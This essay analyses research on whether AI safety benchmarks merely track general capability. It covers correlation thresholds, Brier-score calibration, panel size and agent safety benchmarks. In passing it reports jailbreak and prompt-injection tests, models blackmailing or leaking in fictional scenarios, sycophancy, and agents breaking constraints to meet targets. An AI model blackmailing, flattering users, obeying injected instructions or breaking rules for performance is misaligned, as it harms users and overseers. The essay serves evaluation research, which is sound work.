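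For the jailbreak tests, Ren and colleagues used 410 harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether models refuse. The prompts came from 1,405 human-written templates, from a language model that kept refining its attempts (TAP), and from an algorithm that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply (GCG). For chat models, the correlations were all negative but weak. With 26 models, chance alone gives a correlation above 39% or below −39% about one time in twenty, so the figures of −28.4% and −31.4% are compatible with no relationship. The difference between these figures and ANLI's 81.5% is much too large to be due to chance.

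The split was similar in image recognition. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models find hard to classify, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. For PGD, an attack that makes small, calculated changes to an image, the correlation was −41.8%. The ImageNet-A figure comes from standard models and the PGD figure from models trained to resist attacks, which may account for part of the gap.

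Ren and colleagues describe the difference as one between static tests and dynamic attacks, but this doesn't fit the language results very well because the jailbreaks were transfer attacks, with prompts prepared in advance rather than adapted to each model in the study. The definition of failure may matter more. Greater capability helps a model avoid wrong answers, which count as failures on ANLI, but it doesn't obviously stop the model from helping with requests it should refuse, which is what counts as failure on a jailbreak test.

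The base models' results fit this explanation. Their developers had not trained them to refuse, and their correlations on the jailbreak tests were much more negative, from −61.5% to −79.2%. A more capable base model probably follows harmful prompts more fully. Refusal training appears to have weakened this relationship in chat models.

### Why is a benchmark's name a poor guide?

Ren and colleagues claim that a benchmark's name or rationale does not predict its correlation with general capability. The best evidence for this is that different parts of the same benchmark can correlate differently, even though they share a name, a purpose and makers.

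BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous half, the text does not contain the answer and the model should say so. In the disambiguated half, the text contains the answer, so the questions are in effect a reading test. The correlation with general capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous half and 76.8% for the disambiguated half. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but developers have quoted scores on them as a safety result.

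The scoring rule had a similar effect on TruthfulQA. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge marked them only for truth, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the score also took account of how informative the answers were. A model can avoid every falsehood by declining to comment, so caution is enough to score well on truth alone, but the combined score also requires knowledge. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, had correlations of 18.4% for answers to questions, 34.2% for summaries and 89% for dialogue. Two formulas for measuring calibration gave correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% on the same questions.

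These results are good evidence against judging what a benchmark measures by its name, but weaker evidence against judging it by its tasks. Someone who read the disambiguated BBQ questions could have guessed that models with better reading comprehension would score higher, and BBQ's makers evidently understood this. The HaluEval results would have been much harder to guess.

### What does "around half" count?

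Ren and colleagues say that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability, but don't list the ones they counted. Elsewhere they name nine whose scores a developer could raise just by making a model more capable: ETHICS, TruthfulQA, GPQA, QuALITY, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, ANLI, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. These nine are half of the 18 language benchmarks in the main results, leaving out calibration and counting the three WMDP subjects as one.

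This count includes only positive correlations. Sycophancy, MACHIAVELLI, TAP and WMDP had negative correlations stronger than −40%. Only five of the 18 benchmarks fell between −40% and 40%, the range that Ren and colleagues would call low in either direction: CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval, the ambiguous half of BBQ, the human jailbreaks and GCG. Capability was therefore useful for predicting how models ranked on the other 13, although on some of them higher capability predicted a worse score.

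The figure applies only to the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues selected, which were in common use. A different selection would have given a different share. Their appendix includes SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions with a correlation of 71.7%, and ToxiGen, a test of hate speech detection with a correlation of 30.7%. They left out areas that had no well-established benchmarks, including transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can trigger later).

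Ren and colleagues again caution that a low correlation does not prove a bias benchmark is good, and their results support this. Discrim-Eval's 33.2% correlation is for the largest gap between any two groups. Correlations for specific pairs of groups ranged from −43.2%, for people younger than 60 against people aged 60, to 34.2%, for non-binary people against men. The correlations for CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous half of BBQ both changed sign between base and chat models. A benchmark could produce such figures because it measures something distinct from capability or because it measures hardly anything reliably.

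### Have the results held for newer models?

Ren and colleagues did not expect the correlations to stay the same. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, adamk, Ren and colleagues reported that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and they thought it reasonable to predict the same change for sycophancy. If they were right, more capable models would eventually become less sycophantic. In the comments, adamk said the group did not claim its correlations would persist in more capable models or those with new kinds of safety training.

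Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, provide a partial check on the 2024 results. They ran 56 capability and safety benchmarks on 53 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. The benchmarks included ETHICS, TruthfulQA, BBQ, Discrim-Eval, HarmBench, WMDP and a sycophancy test from the same source as the one used in 2024. They grouped benchmarks by what their makers claim to measure and compared correlations within and between groups, without calculating a capability score. Most of their results therefore describe groups and cannot be compared directly with the 2024 percentages.

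The high correlation for moral knowledge seems to have held. Desai and colleagues took pairs of benchmarks, hid a fifth of the models' answers and tried to predict which were correct. They tried this with a single ability score per model, then with a separate score for each benchmark. When they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark, separate scores improved the prediction by only 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This was the same improvement as for two capability benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when they paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of refusing harmless ones, which do need separate scores.

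TruthfulQA still looks like a test of knowledge. Desai and colleagues classed it as one from the start, following HELM, an earlier large evaluation, and separate scores improved predictions within the knowledge group by only 0.002 on average. Accuracy on BBQ, averaged over its two halves, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. This agrees with the high correlation Ren and colleagues found for the disambiguated half.

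The newer evidence on sycophancy is harder to interpret because Desai and colleagues grouped it with WMDP and a set of questions about advanced AI risks under "unsafe behavior". The group had a strong negative correlation with capability, so there is no sign of the predicted reversal. But WMDP's correlation was so negative in 2024 that it could hide a change in sycophancy's correlation.

WMDP's correlation with capability may be changing among the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. It therefore got at most 334 right, while guessing among four options would get about 250. As a result, one of the most capable models in the panel scored as if it knew little about weapons. A commenter on the LessWrong post, shash42, had anticipated something like this, arguing that the correlation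 could turn positive if developers of later models took steps to reduce the risk from weapons. A panel made up mostly of such models could reverse the correlation, though one model among 53 does not.

The newer results on jailbreak resistance are compatible with those of 2024 but are not direct replications. Desai and colleagues measured refusal on several benchmarks, including HarmBench, but do not report separate results for TAP or GCG. They found that some safety concepts were more closely related to capability than to one another, but refusal was not among them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 against jailbreaks, but with different requests and templates.

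The gap between ANLI and the jailbreak tests in the 2024 study may also come partly from their format. In ANLI a model picks a label, while in a jailbreak test it writes freely and another model judges the result. In the newer data, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than sharing a subject. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests with written answers, and it correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks.

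Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after, to check whether their results depended on the older models. The findings held for both sets, so the link between moral knowledge and capability is less likely to be limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

Their benchmarks do not include MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, QuALITY, ANLI, CrowS-Pairs, MACHIAVELLI or GPQA, so they cannot be used to check those figures. Zhu's leaderboard data from July 2026 provide limited evidence on GPQA. It was one of twelve benchmarks whose average correlation with one another was 0.79, which suggests that it still correlates with general capability among frontier models.

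Honesty remains the largest gap in this evidence. Ren and colleagues call a model honest if its statements match what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Neither they nor Desai and colleagues included a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge, so TruthfulQA's high correlation with general capability does not show whether more capable models are also more honest.

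## What do high, low and negative correlations say about a safety claim?

A high capability correlation has at least three possible explanations. The benchmark may measure capability rather than safety, as the reading questions in QuALITY seem to. Capability may improve the safety property, since a model that understands instructions better is less likely to do damage by misreading them. Or newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety training, so the two rise together without either causing the other. The commenter shash42 raised this last possibility under the post by adamk and colleagues, noting that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers can draw on more safety research.

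| Explanation | Is the newer model safer? | Did safety work make it safer? | Evidence that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark measures capability under another name | The score does not show it | The score does not show it | The benchmark disagrees with other measures of the same property |
| Capability improves the safety property | Yes, in this respect | No | Larger models with the same safety training do better on several different measures of the property |
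| Newer models received more of both | Probably, in this respect | At least partly | The correlation shrinks among models with the same safety training |

A reader cannot tell from the correlation alone why safety scores rise with capability. Suppose a company releases five models, one a year, each more capable than the last and each with a higher score on an honesty benchmark. The capability correlation is 1. It would be 1 if the questions really tested trivia, if better reasoning made the models more honest, if the company had doubled its honesty training every year, or if some mixture of these were true.

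Adam Khoja, the co-author who posts as adamk, agreed with shash42 that the correlations do not establish a causal connection. The correlation with compute doesn't establish one either, because compute and capability rise together. They correlated at 96.5% among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested.

Other evidence can help decide between these explanations. TruthfulQA's correlation was 69.7% among base models, not far below the 81.2% among chat models. Base models don't get the safety training that chat models get, so growth in that training cannot explain most of the correlation. Khoja also suggested calculating correlations among models made with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family, which would hold much of the safety training constant.

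A relabelled capability is harder to distinguish from a real benefit of capability, because the answer depends on the claim. Knowing more facts makes a model more truthful if "truthful" means only that it seldom states falsehoods, but not if it means that the model does not assert what it has reason to reject. The TruthfulQA score could therefore support a claim about accuracy but not one about honesty, even though its correlation with capability is the same in both cases.

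A high correlation can even be a sign of success. adamk and colleagues want researchers to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that those properties improve as models grow. If someone found such a technique for jailbreak resistance and every developer adopted it, scores on jailbreak tests would correlate more strongly with capability, and models would be safer. A company that then trained a larger model could truthfully say that the model resisted jailbreaks better, but not that the company had made differential progress.

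### The calibration case

For one safety property, calibration, a formula shows exactly how capability enters the score. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration for which lower is better, the Brier score and the root mean square (RMS) calibration error.

In its simplest form, the Brier score takes the model's confidence in each answer, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, squares the difference and averages the squares over all questions. It splits into two parts:

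Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is a level of confidence and a is the share of the model's answers at that confidence that are right. The first part is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part is the refinement term, which does not depend on whether the stated confidence is correct. Three invented models, each equally confident in all its answers, show the effect.

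| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Model C | 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

Model C is badly overconfident, since it is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. Yet it has a much better Brier score than Model A, which is perfectly calibrated, only because C gets more answers right.

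Ren and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They reversed both measures so that higher meant better, then correlated each with accuracy on the same questions instead of with the capability score. For chat models on MMLU, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with RMS calibration error. For base models, the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%.

Ren and colleagues also tried temperature tuning, which adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This removes much of the miscalibration and leaves mainly the refinement term, so the Brier score should then follow accuracy even more closely. It did, with a correlation of 99.9% for chat models on MMLU. They say their results did not change significantly with the dataset, which is a little too strong, because the correlation for RMS calibration error was 47.9% on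 PIQA, above their 40% limit for "low". But the Brier score's correlation was far higher on every dataset they tried.

The Brier score still works for comparing calibration methods on a single model. If a method lowers model C's confidence from 99% to 90% without changing its answers, the Brier score falls from 0.0981 to 0.09, and the whole improvement is in calibration. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) similarly advises using the Brier score only for relative comparisons of calibration, because it combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The score is a less reliable guide to calibration when a company compares a new model with an old one, because accuracy changes too.

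The same problem arises in medical predictions. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that even perfect predictions get different Brier scores when some outcomes are harder to predict than others. If a patient's true risk is 10% and the model predicts 10%, the expected score is 0.09. If the true risk and the prediction are both 50%, it is 0.25. Misjudging the risk by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Hoessly therefore advises against comparing Brier scores across groups of patients.

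This difficulty also arises when language models answer the same questions. A model's confidence is supposed to predict whether its own answer will be right, and that outcome differs from model to model. Comparing two models' Brier scores is therefore like comparing predictions for two groups of patients.

Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for both kinds of comparison. They do not want to rely on a norm that researchers hold the model fixed, because people tend to ignore such norms once a measure becomes popular. But the RMS error has a weakness of its own. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives an older split of the Brier score, by Murphy in 1973, which divides the refinement term further:

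refinement term = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − resolution

Resolution measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Model A has no resolution. Its RMS error is zero, but its users can't tell which 40% of its answers to distrust. Resolution matters for safety, but the RMS error leaves it out along with accuracy. Publishing calibration and resolution separately would keep the useful part of the refinement term without rewarding a model just for being right more often.

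### How high is too high?

Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low. As reference points, they use the 81.5% correlation between SAT and ACT math scores and the average correlation of 67.5% between capability benchmarks (standard deviation 14.3 points).

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is 66% for the correlation between the SAT and ACT, 46% for the average correlation for capability benchmarks and 16% for a correlation at the 40% threshold. Ren and colleagues do not explain why they chose that threshold. With 26 models, it happens to be close to the smallest correlation that would rarely arise by chance, but with more models, even a weaker correlation would rarely do so.

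The comparison with college entrance exams probably makes the safety benchmarks look more redundant than they are. Ilić and Gignac found that tests of language models correlate with one another more strongly than human cognitive tests do, so a correlation of 81.5% is less remarkable between two benchmarks for language models than between two exams for students. The 67.5% average is a better comparison because it comes from the same models as the safety results.

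No single cut-off will suit every safety property. Freiesleben argues that a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning partly from its expected relations to other constructs, and that related abilities should correlate. The same applies to safety. Recognising a dangerous situation takes some competence, so a good test of it should correlate with capability, and a correlation near zero would be suspicious. Refusing a plainly harmful request takes much less competence. Benchmark makers could say in advance what correlation they expect and why, so that readers can compare the result with something better than 40%.

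### What can lie behind a low correlation?

A low capability correlation may mean only that a benchmark's scores contain too much chance variation to correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists call the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences, as opposed to chance, a test's reliability. A standard formula shows how unreliability weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

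Suppose that the true correlation between a safety property and capability is 0.80. The capability score has a reliability of 0.95, but the safety benchmark is short and erratic, with a reliability of only 0.25. The observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.25 × 0.95), or 0.39. A property closely tied to capability would then fall just below the 40% line, and the benchmark would look distinct from capability because it was bad. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

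This example is extreme. With the same capability score, noise could push a true correlation of 0.80 below 0.40 only if the safety benchmark's reliability were under about 0.26. Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each benchmark in half and checking how well models' scores on the halves agreed. Reliability was 0.96 or higher for three AI agent safety benchmarks and a jailbreak test. It was 0.70 for a test of whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, low enough to reduce a true correlation of 0.80 to about 0.65. These estimates account for the chance effects of which questions a benchmark contains, but not for differences between runs, because Wang and colleagues ran each model only once.

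So noise of this kind is unlikely to explain a very low correlation on a large, well-made benchmark. It could substantially lower the correlation on a small benchmark, or on one where models' scores hardly differ. Ren and colleagues did not publish reliabilities, so readers cannot correct the low figures for bias benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs. Even with reliabilities, the correction would be rough, because it also magnifies any chance error in the observed correlation. In the example above, it would multiply both by about two.

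Saturation can also hide a relationship, because a rank correlation cannot order models with tied scores. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score. Averaging over three templates removed those ties. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and AgentHarm, a test of whether models carry out harmful multi-step tasks, was 0.50 with one template and 0.72 with three. In the 2024 study, most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs, so its correlation of 46.7% among chat models depends on tiny differences in score.

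Capability may also push a score in opposite directions. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A more capable model may be better at recognising when it should refuse, but it is also more likely to succeed when it doesn't refuse. The two effects can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though capability strongly affects the score. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

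Choosing the scoring rule with the lowest correlation can make a benchmark worse. Wang and colleagues also examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to read records of what an AI agent did and decide which are unsafe. They compared three ways of scoring it.

| Score | What counts | Correlation with MMLU | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Score for always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
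| F1 (official) | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates on unsafe and safe records | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Specificity | Recognising safe records as safe | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who wanted a benchmark unrelated to capability would pick specificity, but it gives a perfect score to a model that never answers "unsafe". The official score has the opposite fault, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models. Balanced accuracy scores both strategies no better than guessing, and it correlates strongly with MMLU, probably because recognising danger in a long record takes knowledge and careful reading. A high correlation here is therefore consistent with a sound measure.

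A low correlation is more convincing when the benchmark is reliable and agrees with another test of the same property. The three-template jailbreak test had a correlation of only 0.08 with a combined MMLU and GPQA score, but its reliability was 0.97 and it agreed well with AgentHarm. That agreement is based on 19 models. Because both tests score compliance with harmful requests, their agreement is evidence about that behaviour and not about safety in general.

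### What does a negative correlation mean?

A benchmark with a correlation of −80% depends on capability as much as one with a correlation of 80%, because capability predicts the order of the models equally well in both cases.

Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about their sycophancy test, which had a correlation of −66.8%. They list it among benchmarks with "low" correlations when they contrast moral knowledge with moral behaviour, but their conclusion reports a significant negative correlation. Its magnitude is almost the same as the 67.5% average correlation between capability benchmarks, so it is not low by their own standard.

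Calling a correlation of −66.8% "low" makes sense only if the question is whether a company could raise the score just by training a more capable model. In that case, −66.8% is better than zero, because more capable models would be expected to score lower. The figure is much less favourable if the question is whether the benchmark measures something distinct from capability. Benchmark makers who report a correlation should therefore keep its sign, and readers should not treat every figure below 40% as evidence of independence.

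The correlation is negative for tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP because Ren and colleagues reversed the accuracy score. With plain accuracy, the correlation for the biology questions would have been 87.5% instead of −87.5%, close to the 89.7% for the medical exam MedQA. In this sense, WMDP is an ordinary knowledge test on dangerous subjects. The sycophancy result is different, because nothing in the scoring forces more capable models to agree with users more often.

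A negative correlation makes some safety claims more credible. If a company's new model is more capable than its predecessor but less sycophantic, greater capability is unlikely to explain the improvement, because more capable models are usually more sycophantic. The same holds for a more capable model that does worse on the WMDP questions, although the company would still have to show that the model lacks the knowledge and isn't just refusing to answer.

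Because safety on WMDP correlates negatively with general capability, a company can make a model look safer by making it less capable at everything. A very small model will get an excellent safety score because it knows little about any subject. Determining whether a method has removed only hazardous knowledge therefore requires checking that the model's other knowledge is intact.

### Is the slope more important than the correlation?

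In a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, the user nostalgebraist argued that how much a safety score rises with capability matters more than the correlation. The 2024 paper treats a high slope as a second condition for safetywashing, but its methods section never defines the slope. If it means the slope of a straight line fitted through the models' scores, then:

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores ÷ spread of capability scores)

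where spread means standard deviation and the correlation is the ordinary kind, not the rank correlation. Once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how widely the scores vary. Nostalgebraist therefore proposed reporting the correlation and the variance of the safety scores, or else the slope alone, because a company can use a benchmark for safetywashing only if the score rises a lot with capability.

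A benchmark with a lower correlation with capability can still show a larger gain as capability rises. In an invented example, a set of models has capability scores with a standard deviation of 3, roughly as in the 2024 study. Their scores on one benchmark have a correlation of 0.9 with capability and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while their scores on another have a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 20 points. The smallest and largest Llama-2 chat models differed in capability by about 3.1 units. A gap that size would be expected to raise the score by about 0.9 points on the first benchmark and about 10 points on the second, so the second would give a company a much larger gain to advertise.

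Khoja replied that the group had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks. He agreed that the variance of the scores was a more natural way to make the point about slope. He argued that if scores hardly vary among models of very different capability, a method that targets safety will usually produce a gain large enough to stand out. He added that this is not always true, and that scores can also vary little for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality, such as when every model passes the test.

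Nostalgebraist's objection is sound as far as safetywashing is concerned. The slope also has a statistical advantage, because noise in the safety scores weakens the correlation but does not, on average, change the slope. But the slope depends on the units. A slope in percentage points cannot be compared with one in Chatbot Arena's rating points, and a slope of five points means more on a benchmark where models range from 80% to 90% than on one where they range from 0% to 100%. The slope also reveals little about how closely individual models follow the trend. The correlation and the slope come from the same table of scores, so benchmark makers can easily publish both.

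### Does the benchmark diagnose or set a target?

These readings apply only to benchmarks whose scores people want to raise. adamk and colleagues call these "hill-climbing" benchmarks and exclude diagnostic ones from their argument. On a diagnostic test of whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, a low correlation would be the worrying result, since it could mean the test is noisy or the most capable models are refusing to show what they can do.

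Many benchmarks serve both purposes. Regulators can use WMDP to measure how much a model knows about weapons, while researchers developing ways to remove that knowledge compete to improve the reversed score. GPQA's high correlation is not a problem when a company uses the test to describe a model's scientific knowledge, but it is a problem if the company presents a higher score as progress in supervising AI systems. Readers therefore need to know what a company claims a score shows before they can decide whether a high correlation counts against that claim.

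## How much does the figure depend on which models are tested?

A benchmark's capability correlation depends on the model panel, the set of models used to calculate it. A different panel will give a somewhat different figure, partly by chance and partly because it contains different kinds of models. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between one R-Judge score and MMLU fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as they added models.

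### How large is the chance error?

To estimate chance error, statisticians treat the models in a panel as a random sample from a larger population of models. They convert the correlation r to another scale, z, on which the error is about the same size for weak and strong correlations. This is the Fisher transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

standard error of z = √(1.06 ÷ (n − 3))

Here n is the number of models, and the 1.06 adjusts for using ranks. The 2024 study included 26 chat models. With that many models and an observed correlation of 0.40, z is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.21. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to correlations gives an approximate 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.69. A benchmark at Ren and colleagues' threshold for a low correlation could therefore be unrelated to capability, or as closely related to it as two typical capability benchmarks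 are to each other.

| Number of models | Interval around 0.40 | Interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.33 to 0.83 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
| 26 | 0.00 to 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.13 to 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.56 | 0.71 to 0.86 |

Strong correlations have narrower intervals, so the high figures from the 2024 study are more certain than the low ones. TruthfulQA's 81.2% has an interval of about 61% to 91%, all of it above the 40% line. For CrowS-Pairs, at 28.5%, the interval runs from about −13% to 61%, so the study does not establish that this bias benchmark has a low correlation. MT-Bench's correlation is 78.7% for chat models and 64.2% for base models, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

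Researchers can also estimate the error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random panel from the models already tested and recalculating the figure. *Benchmark^2* (2026), which rates the quality of benchmarks, used a bootstrap on one rating of a small mathematics test and got an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. The paper attributes the interval's width to the choice of models.

Benchmark makers test the models they can afford and get access to, so real panels are not random samples. Readers usually want to know what to make of the next model's score, and for that purpose the panel is only a sample, probably a skewed one. There would be no sampling error if readers cared only about the models tested.

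The formula also assumes that each model is independent evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow. A developer often releases several sizes of a model with similar training data and the same safety training, and other companies adapt existing models. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of language models from the text they generate and uses distance on the tree to predict benchmark performance.

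Linguists have the same problem when they compare languages. If Spanish, Portuguese and Italian share a feature, they may all have inherited it from Latin, in which case they count as one observation instead of three. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), a study of related languages, therefore accounts for the family tree in its statistics.

Suppose that 26 models came from eight developers and all models from the same developer behaved identically. There would then be only eight independent observations, and the interval around 0.40 would run from −0.45 to 0.87. Models from the same developer do differ, especially in capability, so the true uncertainty lies between this extreme and the textbook interval.

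### What happened as one panel grew?

Wang and colleagues studied whether a company choosing a model for an AI agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers, on R-Judge, AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The last two test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

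Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and these three benchmarks ranked them differently. Only five completed AgentDojo, too few to support any conclusion. Wang and colleagues later extended two other tests to about 40 models from 12 developers, and several correlations changed a great deal as they added models.

| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
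| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.16 (20 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and jailbreak resistance | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between specificity (recognising safe records as safe) and staying out of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. The relationship disappeared with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The Fisher interval for the original seven-model correlation runs from −0.94 to 0.25, so it was never good evidence of a trade-off. The 18-model correlation is also unstable, since removing a single developer's models could move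 it to −0.22 or 0.39.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to attribute to chance. With nine models, the interval around 0.85 runs from 0.41 to 0.97, which excludes the later figure. But the later figure's interval is also wide, from −0.32 to 0.57, so a true correlation of about 0.5 would be compatible with both. The first nine models may also have differed from the rest. Someone who stopped at nine models would have reported a higher correlation than TruthfulQA's for a score that looks nearly independent of capability when 20 are tested.

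Balanced accuracy, which also gives credit for catching unsafe records, depended much less on which models were tested. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 across the 20 models and stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer Wang and colleagues left out. Its correlation with GPQA was lower, at 0.49, and ranged from 0.42 to 0.67. More capable models are probably better at catching unsafe records, regardless of developer. Specificity depends more on how readily a model flags records as unsafe, which may reflect how its developer trained it.

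In the original panel, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in the fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. Among the 19 models added later, the correlation was 0.07, which brought the overall correlation to −0.16. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so there may have been no real change. Before collecting the last 13 models, Wang and colleagues predicted that the overall correlation would be between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell in that range, but its interval, from −0.54 to 0.22, still included −0.44.

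A different mix of developers could not explain the shift by itself, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. Newer models may behave differently from older ones, but the data do not establish this. The rise in the jailbreak correlation is equally uncertain, since the interval for the change runs from −0.14 to 0.69.

The difference between two benchmarks' correlations with capability was much steadier. On the 20 models with both results, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer service tasks from τ²-Bench and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail or leaks. The difference of about one stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 when Wang and colleagues removed any one model or developer. A small panel can therefore show that two benchmarks relate to capability very differently, even when it gives only a rough idea of each correlation. But Wang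 and colleagues did not run the customer service tasks on the newer models, so they could not check the difference on the larger panel.

### Which relationships remained after adjusting for capability?

Wang and colleagues also compared the safety benchmarks with the three other tests after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores. A positive number in the table means that, among models of similar measured capability, those with better safety scores tended to do better on the other test.

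| Safety score | Customer service tasks | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is clearly distinguishable from chance. It changed little, to 0.75, when Wang and colleagues used only the 18 models common to all the comparisons. The weaker correlations changed more. The correlation between InjecAgent and the blackmail test rose from 0.28 to 0.47 on the same 18 models, while the correlation for R-Judge specificity was 0.41 with 18 models, 0.37 with 20 and 0.23 with 25.

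Related models also add to the uncertainty in the 0.72 correlation. The textbook formula gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for the 19 models. Wang and colleagues instead drew developers at random, keeping each developer's models together, and got an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no valid AgentHarm result. Whatever scores Wang and colleagues assigned to them, the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but in the least favourable case the interval widened to between −0.22 and 0.90.

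They call all their analyses exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results and nobody independently timestamped their plans. The panels were also too small to detect moderate relationships reliably. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The weak correlations with the customer service tasks therefore do not show that safety scores are unrelated to task success.

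MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning on exam questions, not planning or tool use, so a correlation that remains after adjusting for them could still reflect agentic skill. The intervals also don't account for variation between runs.

### What changes with newer models?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) had already compared safety rankings across twelve newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rankings came from AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically, was 0.10 across the eleven models with complete results. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

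Some models ranked near the top for safety on one benchmark and near the bottom on another. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm, but every attack on them in AgentDojo succeeded. Noise in AgentDojo probably doesn't explain this, because the models ranked similarly in four of its five simulated workplaces, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.92.

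Li and colleagues consider the result consistent with the four benchmarks measuring independent aspects of safety. They may be right, but InjecAgent added almost nothing to the comparison because ten of the twelve models resisted all 50 of its attacks and tied for first place. AgentHarm also separated most of the models poorly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 for harmful behaviour and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.20, which put them several places apart in the ranking, but their 95% intervals overlapped.

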